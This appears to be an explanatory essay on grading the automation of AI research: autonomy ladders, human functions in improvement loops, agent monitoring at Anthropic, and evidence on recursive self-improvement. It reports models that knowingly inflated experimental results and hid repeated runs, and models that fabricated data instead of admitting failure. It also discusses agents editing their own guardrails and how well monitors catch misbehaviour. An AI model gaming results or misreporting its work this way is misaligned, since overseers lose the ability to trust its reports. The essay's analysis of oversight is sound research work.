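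| OpenAI's intervention count | Human help in successful tasks | Harder or easier tasks |
| OpenAI's completion rate | Success on delegated tasks | Researchers' choices about what to delegate |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | New projects or priorities |
| Capital's share of spending | Money spent on computers and other equipment instead of people | Prices and salaries |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in important choices | The definition of "high-stakes" |

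Chan and colleagues are particularly concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the R&D process needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers may have more time to review them. But automation can also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to review and researchers may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to find errors.

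Anthropic's second measure gives some idea of the scale. In August, staff had about 30,000 agents running at once on one of the company's platforms. According to IT之家, real-time monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions that month, or more than 20,000. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human. Engineers presumably also check their own agents' results, so those 50 transcripts aren't the only work humans review. But the figures show that "supervises" in the definition of AL4 can include leaving much of the checking to automated systems.

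박정환 says the monitors covered 100% of agent activity, but coverage doesn't measure how many bad actions they missed. To measure that, 박정환 suggests publishing how often the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour and letting outsiders test them independently.

### Can a share of tasks describe a whole loop?

In the hypothetical bug-fixing loop, software writes 200 edits, carries out 20,000 test runs and picks the three best variants in each of the twenty rounds. The team lead reviews those picks twenty times, and the team sets the objective, defines the search space and deploys the result. If each of these actions counts as one task, software does 99.9% of the tasks, but it does the work for only three of the six functions: proposing, evaluating and selecting variants. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the humans could redirect the whole loop by changing the score.

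Anthropic groups tasks into kinds of work, which avoids counting every test run separately. But anyone building such an index has to decide how much each kind counts. Choosing the goal of a training run may take one meeting, while preparing its data takes months. If tasks are weighted by time, choosing the goal counts for almost nothing, but if they are weighted equally, splitting data preparation into ten tasks gives it ten times the weight. Epoch's rule of splitting tasks that AI will automate at different times is sensible for tracking progress, but it doesn't determine how important each piece is.

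A list of tasks also leaves out what happens between them. If a project has ten steps and an agent does each one correctly 90% of the time, it will complete all ten without an error only about 35% of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. A human who connects the steps can catch those mistakes. An agent could therefore get good ratings on every task in a loop and still be unable to run the loop on its own.

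Epoch AI tested something closer to a whole research project with InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a new machine-learning technique and compares the result with a method from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from a comparison with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

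Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. Neither model had internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results, and decide when to try something else.

Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

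Both models reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. The evaluators had to check every result themselves.

This example shows how rating tasks separately can miss the effect of one task on the next. "Write up the results" might look like an easy task for AI to lead, since the models produced detailed accounts without help, but if an account is misleading, whoever selects the next variant will choose badly. The agents worked through the whole project without human involvement, which sounds like AL5, but a company that wanted to use their findings would need a human to check them. An agent can therefore run at a higher level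 than the one at which people can rely on its work.

InnovationEval used only one comparison paper, SDPO, and papers like it describe ideas that worked. Many human researchers given the same computing time would also fail to invent something as good, so the 15% doesn't compare the agents with a typical researcher. Newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished their write-up. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it based its method on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea was still difficult even when the model didn't have to invent it. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the 15% may soon be out of date.

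AI does much better on some parts of the process. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results when the research problem is fixed and a separate agent writes all the code. A model that needs half as much computing as an expert to match the expert's result is scored as having twice the taste. Across eight tasks, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, which was the best human attempt at each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end is above the expert baseline.

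TasteVal and InnovationEval used different problems and mostly different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but their results are compatible. An agent can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment when somebody has defined the problem and supplied a reliable coder, yet do poorly when it also has to find the idea, build it and report honestly on whether it worked. A list of tasks would rightly record the first ability as progress, but only a test of the whole project would reveal the second problem.

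The tasks may also change. Epoch's researchers point out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos if they have other ways to share results, and that future AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A company that kept using a list from July 2026 could report a stable share of automated work while most of its progress came from activities not on the list. Updating the list would fix this but make the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

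Even in InnovationEval, people chose the problem, the baseline and the budget. In September, OpenAI described a similar division in its own research, with people still setting the research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These decisions would make up a small part of any list of tasks, so the share of work at AL4 could rise from 26% to 90% while people still made all of them.

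## Which human functions should define each level?

People at OpenAI spend little time on the decisions they still make, but any of those decisions could separate one level from the next. Software already does most of the proposing and evaluating in the loops that people want to grade. That leaves four human functions that could define the levels: setting the objective, defining the search space, selecting variants and deploying the result.

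A function makes a good dividing line if handing it over changes something important and somebody can confirm that it happened. One can therefore ask whether the loop stops without the human, whether the human's choice changes what the loop produces, and whether an outsider can check who made the choice. For the invented bug-fixing loop, the answers are roughly these:

| Function | Does the loop stop without the human? | Does the human's choice change the result? | Can an outsider check who chose? |
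|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Not once it has started | Yes, usually more than any other choice | Partly, because the score is on file but the idea may have come from an AI |
| Defining the search space | Not once it has started | Yes, by ruling some changes out | Yes, from access permissions |
| Selecting variants | Yes, if the loop waits for approval | Only when the human overrules the scores | Yes, though the record won't show how carefully the human looked |
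| Deploying the result | No, but customers never get the new agent | It changes what people use, and sometimes what the next loop starts from | Yes, from release records |

### Setting the objective

The best argument for this criterion is that choosing what to work on may be the hardest job to hand over. Chen, Wang and Qu divide this job into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed direction is sound and worth the resources. The second is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering.

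Judging a proposal is a form of checking, so researchers can test how well AI does it. The survey describes SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals, and SoundnessBench concludes that the models aren't yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

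Choosing the questions is harder to test, because nothing inside the loop measures whether they still matter. If the team's customers moved to a new product, fixing the 100 old bugs would still raise the score. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a related worry about AI scientists, the McNamara fallacy, in which people pursue what they can measure at the expense of what is important.

They also propose testing whether a system notices that it has been given a deliberately outdated objective. Researchers could record how much evidence it needs before abandoning the objective, or whether it ever drops a line of work while the score is still rising and later turns out to have been right. Nobody had built such a benchmark by July 2026, and the existing evidence is indirect. In one set of physics simulations, agents found the correct answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. They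 failed to rethink the explanation, but the simulations didn't test whether they could choose objectives.

The main argument against this criterion is that people set the objective in nearly all the loops that the survey covers, so a scale based on objectives alone would put almost all of today's systems on one level.

The objective also has two parts, the purpose and the score, and an AI can take over the score while people keep control of the purpose. Chen, Wang and Qu count at least five separate projects in 2026 that improved the evaluator along with the system it evaluates. In one of them, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluation criterion evolves with the agents. Saying that "humans set the objective" for such a system could be true but misleading.

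An outsider would also struggle to tell who really chose. If a manager asks an agent for ten project ideas and approves the one at the top of the list, the records will show a human decision even if the agent's ranking determined the choice.

On the other hand, people can keep this function with little effort. Tan points out that the highest-stakes decisions in a computer system are also the rarest, while the most frequent ones matter least individually. The invented team would need only a meeting or two if people had to set the objective, but would be interrupted twenty times if they had to select the variants.

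### Defining the search space

Unlike a veto, a limit on the search space keeps working when nobody is watching. It also protects the other human functions, because an agent that can't edit the scoring code, the selection rule or the installation system can't take over those functions without anyone noticing.

This works only if the limit is out of the agent's reach. Chen, Wang and Qu describe an argument from safety research that any control inside an agent's running program can be affected by whatever influences the agent. An agent with enough access to that program could then modify its own guardrails. An outsider can check a limit outside the program fairly directly, by reading the access permissions or trying to edit a locked file from the agent's account.

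People's choices about how a search works also seem to matter a lot. The survey reports controlled studies in which the success of AI systems that search for better programs depended heavily on the search setup around the model, such as whether the budget went to many shallow attempts or a few deep ones. In another system, LEVI, a better-designed search could substitute for a larger model. This evidence covers budgets and selection rules as well as the search space, so it supports the general point more strongly than it supports this particular criterion.

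Search spaces are hard to grade because they vary by degree and their size is a poor guide to their importance. Letting the agent edit a thousand more help pages would hardly matter, while letting it edit the file that calculates the score would change the whole loop. A team could also let the agent edit everything from the first day and never review that decision, and humans would still technically have defined the search space. A scale could avoid both problems by listing what the agent cannot change instead of measuring how much it can. The obvious items to list are the score, the selection rule, the human veto and the budget.

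### Selecting variants

Only one of the four functions, selection, comes up in every round, so only its absence can stop the invented loop halfway. Selection also separates existing systems better than the other functions do. Chen, Wang and Qu grade each loop by who validates the improvement. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person reviews each change. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, software produces the signal, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

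But whether the loop stops is just a setting, because the team could let it continue if the lead doesn't reply.

Her effect on the result is also easy to overstate. The team could report how often she overruled the scores, which here was zero times out of sixty. Letting the program make the selections would have raised the loop's level in this run without changing the result.

A loop can do well without human selection. A-Evolve-Training, which ran a model's later training stages by itself, scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87. Chen, Wang and Qu report that it placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. However, it could check its results against an outside score, which many research problems lack.

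The survey also describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content fell by 55% as the models increasingly rephrased themselves. A single verification step in the third round led them to produce new content again. So the loop needed an outside check, but not necessarily a human one. Human selection is probably most valuable where the automatic tests are weakest.

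How people select also matters. In an economics study that the survey cites, the reliability of the results depended less on the model's capability than on how people and machines divided the thinking, such as whether people committed themselves in advance and in what order they made decisions. The team lead would add a second opinion if she chose her three variants before seeing the scores, but she might add very little if she saw the scores first. A level defined only as "a human selects" would cover both cases.

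### Deploying the result

Deployment has the clearest records. A release has a date, a version number and an account that authorised it, so an inspector can find out who approved it without understanding the research. Deployment is also when a bad variant can start to hurt people outside the team. Tan treats it as a separate kind of decision from writing new code. Writing code produces a candidate, and something else must decide whether to admit it, when to install it and how to reverse it.

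The records are only useful if the AI doesn't write them. Chen, Wang and Qu report a test called SciIntegrity-Bench, which put seven leading models in situations where the only correct response was to admit failure. The models failed 34.2% of the time. When the data they needed were missing, all seven models made up data, although some disclosed it. So an agent's own account of who approved a release isn't good evidence.

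A weakness of grading research by who approves deployment is that deployment comes last. A team that wrote every edit by hand would get the same level as a team that hadn't looked at its loop for six months, if a human approved the release in both cases.

Deployment is also easy to define too narrowly. The hypothetical team could use the new agent internally for months, even to build the next one, and truthfully say it hadn't released anything. A level based on deployment has to count this internal use.

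Automatic deployment isn't always a sign of AI authority. Many software companies let a simple program install any update that passes its tests. People wrote the program and chose the tests, and the program can't change either.

Each criterion therefore suits a different purpose. Deployment is best for a rule meant to protect the public, and selection is best for tracking how people run loops today. The search space matters most to someone worried that an AI will take over functions nobody gave it. The objective belongs near the top of any scale, because an AI that sets its own purpose could make the other three human roles much less meaningful. Putting all four in one ladder, however, creates a new problem.

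### The arithmetic of ladders

If either a human or an AI has the final say on each of the four functions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible allocations. This count treats a fixed program as an AI if nobody reviews its choices.

If humans start with all four functions and hand them over one at a time, the ladder covers five allocations. The functions can be handed over in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. A single ladder can follow only one of these orders, and it has no level for the other 11 of the 16 possible allocations.

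In one version of the bug-fixing loop, a program selects the variants and the team decides what to install. In another, the lead selects the variants by hand and a program installs the winner overnight. Neither version is more autonomous, because each automates a function that people perform in the other. A ladder that automates selection before deployment has a level only for the first version, and one that automates deployment first has a level only for the second.

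Nearly half of all comparisons between allocations depend on which ladder someone chose. Without further assumptions, one allocation ranks above another only if the AI holds every function it holds in the other, plus at least one more. The 16 allocations form 120 pairs, of which 65 have a clear order by this test and 55 don't. Letting the human and the AI share a function raises the number of allocations to 81 and the number of possible ladders to 2,520.

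Defenders of ladders can reply that most of these orders are unrealistic. On Tan's scale, authority over one level includes authority over those below it, and something similar may hold here. An AI that defines the search space could include the selection rule in it and then rewrite the rule. If control of the search space always brings control of selection, the AI can't take over the search space before selection, which rules out 12 of the 24 orders and 4 of the 16 allocations.

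That still leaves twelve orders. The argument also depends on how the team builds the loop. For example, an AI that could widen its search space would gain no control over selection if the lead's veto ran on a separate computer that the AI couldn't access.

A better defence is that real systems tend to leave the same functions to people. Closed loops are rare in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, and people nearly always keep control of deployment. A ladder in which people hand over selection first and the objective last would fit most of these systems reasonably well. It would fit unusual systems less well, and those are often the ones people most want to grade.

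### How engineers handled this before

In 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels for dividing a decision between a human and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. Over the next three levels it lists the options, narrows them down and then recommends one. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in whether it has to tell the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

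These levels describe selection in more detail than most of the newer scales do. The invented loop is at level 5 while it waits for the lead's approval, and at level 6 if it continues after an hour without a reply. But the levels work best for one decision at a time, since the same team could be at level 5 for selecting variants, level 1 for setting the objective and level 10 for proposing edits.

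In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

In the bug-fixing loop, running the tests is information acquisition, comparing the scores is analysis, picking three variants is action selection, and installing one is action implementation. The model has no function for choosing the objective, much as the driving levels leave out choosing the destination. Ten levels for each of the four functions would give 10,000 possible profiles, which helps explain why people kept returning to single numbers.

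Engineers of unmanned vehicles separated the human role from the difficulty of the job. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) describes measurements along three axes. NIST, the American standards agency that published the framework, names them mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Only human independence concerns who does what. On axes like these, a loop that fixes spelling mistakes and one that redesigns a training method could have the same human independence but very different mission complexity. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model of how several measurements could combine into one level, so even this framework leaves open how to merge them.

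If a lead must approve each variant, the loop stops when she doesn't respond, but if she only has an hour to object, it continues after the hour. Some engineers object to degrees of autonomy altogether. According to the aviation magazine eVTOL News, a system either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. Recording only yes or no for each entry would make profiles simpler, but it would put these two loops in the same category.

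A more serious objection applies to both profiles and ladders. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators actually behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real life. A profile can record that the lead has a veto, but somebody has to observe her at work to learn whether she will use it well.

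### Telecom levels

Telephone companies have probably gone furthest in grading functions separately. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) is a standard for mobile networks, published by a European standards body. It sorts the work of running a network into five kinds of task and specifies who does each one at each level:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
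|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | Human |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose phone reception is poor in one part of a city. Awareness means collecting data on signal strength, and analysis means finding out why the signal is weak and working out possible fixes. Decision means choosing a fix, such as tilting an antenna, and execution means carrying it out. Intent handling connects these steps to what the operator originally wanted.

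People keep intent handling longest of the five tasks. It is entirely human up to Level 3, and the system takes it over completely only at Level 5. Tan sees this as a forerunner of the principle that humans should own a system's purpose, but the resemblance is loose. ETSI defines intent handling as translating what an operator or customer wants into detailed instructions, then checking whether the network delivered it. Deciding what to want isn't one of the five tasks, so a person outside the system could still do that at Level 5.

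ETSI's standards work on fixed optical networks makes a similar distinction. At Level 4 for improving the quality of home connections, people choose which areas and services to monitor, and the system writes the monitoring rules (ETSI, 2025). In an improvement loop, that would be like the team choosing the purpose and the AI defining the score.

The mobile standard also covers something like the search space, though less explicitly. Up to Level 3, the system works within rules and policies that people wrote. At Level 4, it can produce those rules itself from the operator's intent, but people still supply the rules for translating that intent, so they control the limits indirectly.

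Authority hardly changes across the levels, because a note to the table gives human-reviewed decisions priority over conflicting system decisions at every level. The levels therefore mainly grade who does the work. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a paper on AI agents for networks, describes the related method of the industry association TM Forum as grading how much of the decision loop the system owns. The paper adds a separate scale for the kind of interface an agent uses to act on the network, because an agent at any autonomy level could use any kind. This is another reason to treat what an agent can change separately from who approves the change.

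Five tasks with three possible entries each give 243 profiles, and the table defines six of them. Telecom engineers therefore chose an order, as does everyone who writes an autonomy scale, but their published table shows it openly.

### Is a single level worth having?

The case for one number is mostly practical. According to ETSI, a shared scale provides a common basis for measurement, helps with planning in stages, and helps companies decide what technology to buy. RoboticLab adds that different regulations might apply at different levels. A law requiring a licence for Level 4 systems is short and companies can plan for it, whereas a law with sixteen cases would be very hard to write and even harder to enforce.

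But a rule can be short without mentioning a level. "A named person must approve every deployment, including internal ones" is one sentence, and it applies to all sixteen allocations. The company also knows exactly what it has to do, whereas under a rule about Level 4, people would first have to argue over whether the loop is Level 4. Levels are more useful to a regulator who wants duties to increase gradually as people hand over more functions, or who doesn't yet know which function will matter most.

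A single number is useful for public communication because people are much more likely to remember that a company moved from Level 2 to Level 3 than to remember a table. That makes it important to know what the number leaves out, which depends on how it was calculated.

### Four ways to merge a profile

To compare the methods, suppose that each function gets a score from 0 to 4:

- **0:** a human decides alone.
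- **1:** the AI suggests and a human decides.
- **2:** software decides but needs approval each time.
- **3:** software decides and a human can reverse it.
- **4:** software decides alone.

The invented loop scores 0 for the objective, 0 for the search space, 2 for selection and 0 for deployment. The table shows its merged level and what happens if the team either drops the lead's approval or keeps it but lets a program install the winner by itself.

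| Merging rule | Original loop | No approval of variants | Automatic deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Highest function | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Selection decides | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment decides | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The lowest-function rule, which Hung and colleagues use for laboratories, sets a system's level by its least automated function. It identifies bottlenecks but is nearly useless as a warning, because a team could hand everything except the choice of objective to the AI and the loop would still be graded level 0.

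Grading a loop by its most automated function has the opposite fault. The grade reflects any complete handover, but it is the same whether humans have handed over one function or all four.

The average responds to both changes, but it treats the scores as quantities. A loop in which the AI only makes suggestions about all four functions averages 1, and so does a loop in which software fully controls selection and nothing else. The average also depends on how many functions are included. If the team added proposing and evaluating at 4 each, the original loop's average would rise from 0.5 to about 1.7 without any change to the loop.

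Weights can correct for some of this, but someone has to choose them. In ETSI's example method, the network operator does, perhaps by the importance or difficulty of each task. If the invented team gave selection a weight of 0.7 and the other functions 0.1 each, its loop would score 1.4. If it gave selection 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, the same loop would score 0.2. An operator that uses the score to plan its own upgrades has little reason to skew the weights, but an AI company that wanted to avoid a regulation would have a strong one.

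Defining each level by one decisive function is the most transparent method, because everyone knows what the number means and what it leaves out. The drawback is that a level based only on selection, for example, would be the same whether or not deployment is automatic.

Telecom evaluators can also match a profile to the nearest published pattern, which is straightforward when the profile fits one of the patterns. In an example from an ETSI (2025) report on evaluating mobile networks, the system collects data, identifies coverage problems and finds their causes using rules that people specified. It also carries out the fixes, while people choose the fixes and do everything else, so the system is at Level 2. To distinguish between systems at the same level, the report suggests a numerical score but leaves the formula to each evaluator, and it concludes that the score doesn't need a standard.

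Of these methods, grading by one decisive function seems the best way to assign a single level, as long as the level names that function. "Selection level 2" is only one word longer than "Level 2", and it makes clear that the level does not describe deployment. It is also worth reporting the score for every task next to the overall score, as evaluators do under ETSI's fixed-network method.

### One option: a function-by-function table

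The table below shows one possible way to report each function in a loop separately. It is not an established standard. Each function gets an H if people decide, an S if people share the decision with software, or an A if software decides without human approval.

| Function | H | S | A | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People choose the purpose and the score | AI proposes a change to either, and people approve it | AI can change either by itself | Every version of the score, and who proposed each change |
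| Defining the search space | People list what may change | AI asks for wider access, and people grant it | AI can widen its own limits | Access permissions, and attempts to edit locked files |
| Selecting variants | People pick the survivors | Software picks, and people can reject | The next round starts without human review | Approvals, and how often people overruled the scores |
| Deploying the result | People decide what to install | Software prepares a release, and people approve it | Software installs it without approval | Release records, including internal use |

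The bug-fixing loop is H-H-S-H. Removing the lead's approval makes it H-H-A-H, and automatic deployment makes it H-H-S-A. The codes keep these two changes distinct, although they are hard to compare on a ladder. The team could add more rows, such as one for who controls the budget.

The letters don't rank loops or show who does the labour. The human approval that the International Dialogues statement calls for would require at least an S under selection, deployment or both, though the statement doesn't specify which. Recording the human assistance it also calls for would require a second set of letters.

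## Does a higher level mean faster or more dangerous improvement?

A level describes who does the work or makes the decisions, though people often want one because they expect it to show when improvement becomes fast or dangerous. A loop's speed depends on how long each round takes and how much the system gains from it, and both can change while the human role stays the same.

### A supervised loop that improves faster

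Suppose two teams start with the same bug-fixing agent, which repairs 40 of 100 old bugs. The first team's lead must approve the variants that survive testing. Testing takes 23 hours and her review takes one, so the loop completes one round a day. The second team has no reviewer. To save money, it tests each variant on only 25 of the bugs, so its loop completes four rounds a day but often keeps variants that scored well by luck.

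| | Supervised loop | Unsupervised loop |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per day | 1 | 4 |
| Average gain per round | 1.5 bugs | 0.25 bugs |
| Gain per day | 1.5 bugs | 1 bug |
| Bugs repaired after 20 days | 70 | 60 |

The supervised loop has the lower level on any scale that grades who selects the variants, yet it improves 50% faster. Dropping the lead's approval would raise the loop's level but save only one hour in 24, enough for about one extra bug over the 20 days. The second team could overtake it by doubling its computers and running eight rounds a day, without changing its own level.

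A slow reviewer would reverse the result. If the lead took five days to answer each request, her loop would finish only three rounds in 20 days, and removing her would make it about six times as fast. So a higher level sometimes brings more speed, but only where waiting for people takes up much of the time.

### Strong feedback with people still involved

These two loops gain a steady number of bugs per round. The bigger worry about recursive self-improvement is that each gain makes the next one larger. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this with three quantities:

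- **Recursive gain (*a*)** is how much better AI could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- **Operational closure (χ)** is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- **Frontier hardness (σ)** is how quickly further progress gets more difficult.

Together they give a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, much like the one for a disease. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

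Suppose two laboratories both have an *a* of 3 and a σ of 2. In one, people quickly check the AI's ideas and pass on the good ones, so χ is 0.8 and R is 1.2. The other has no human review, but many of its AI's ideas fail when tested, so χ is 0.5 and R is 0.75. Only the laboratory with human reviewers has self-amplifying improvement. These numbers are invented, but the paper makes the same point in general terms. It also warns that human review can become a bottleneck as the volume of research grows, which would lower χ.

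In the model's simplest version, more staff or computers make progress faster without changing R, so a company can advance quickly with R below 1 or slowly with R just above it. The length of the development cycle also limits speed. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, the extra progress can at most double every six months, however many computers the company buys.

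In the paper's simulations, AI reaches the paper's threshold for AGI after 24 years without feedback, about 21 years with weak feedback (R always below 1), and four and a half years with the strongest feedback. In the strongest case, superintelligence follows less than six months later. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the main quantities. The main scenarios also all use the same formula for closure, so they don't test what happens when humans do more or less of the work. The model is good evidence that strong feedback and human participation are compatible, but it doesn't show how often they occur together.

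Grading one laboratory may also not be enough, because if laboratories learn from each other's improvements, the network can have a reproduction number above 1 even when each laboratory by itself is below 1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from a real company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free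 use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

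METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, AI supplied 80% of the increase, and without AI the pace would have reached only 1.2 times its earlier level. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% figure is much harder to check than the pace, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with other evidence. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

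Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the estimate and notes that it appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market launch. A company selling shares might well benefit from a report that its AI speeds up its own research, but Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

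The overall acceleration therefore seems fairly likely, but the 80% is an informed guess that outsiders can't test. The acceleration didn't require the top autonomy level, AL5, since Anthropic's own index put none of its research at that level in August.

### Does handing over more tasks speed up progress?

In September, before METR published its findings, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against reading too much into that index. He argued that delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process and speeding up progress are different things, and that none of them amounts to recursive self-improvement.

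His main precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Anthropic's figures support part of this. Its engineers came to produce eight times as many lines of code a day, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

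Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers produce more while the field advances more slowly. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He expects that even automating every task wouldn't cause a sudden jump, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

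The strongest reply comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, although she doesn't address Narayanan directly. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR's figure measures how quickly the models improve, so it is evidence about progress and not merely about delegation. She argues that a doubling also implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves:

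1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computers takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
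3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's best guess is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, but that agreement is weak support because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The second step also depends heavily on its assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as computers, the required boost would be about 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9.

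Cotra argues against the claim that delegation may not speed up AI progress at all. The argument doesn't show that the whole process is automatic, or that better benchmark scores bring equal benefits outside the laboratory. Narayanan could accept METR's figure and still be right that people remain essential.

They disagree mainly about what happens next. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In his longer essay, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but uses the history of technologies such as electricity to explain why he isn't very worried. He expects bottlenecks outside AI research to limit its effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Recent forecasts, at least, were too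 low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What company safety frameworks measure

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model's effect on AI research calls for more caution. The main thresholds concern pace, cost and the replacement of research staff. The entry for Anthropic is based on Cotra's summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other two entries come from those companies' 2025 frameworks.

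| Company | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research | Pace and its cause |
| OpenAI | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Replacement of staff, or pace |
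| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable total cost | Replacement of staff, and cost |

Google DeepMind also had a threshold for AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes the company's concern that someone could misuse a model that reached this threshold to obtain or spread other powerful AI unsafely. Someone could do this whether or not the model works alone.

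A company could cross Anthropic's threshold even if a person approved every experiment and release, while a laboratory that ran entirely by itself but made slow progress would stay below it. METR (2026) made a similar point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

But pace is hard to measure near a threshold. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's 1.97 are practically the same number, but both are close to a threshold that matters. The choice of baseline could also decide whether the threshold has been crossed. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

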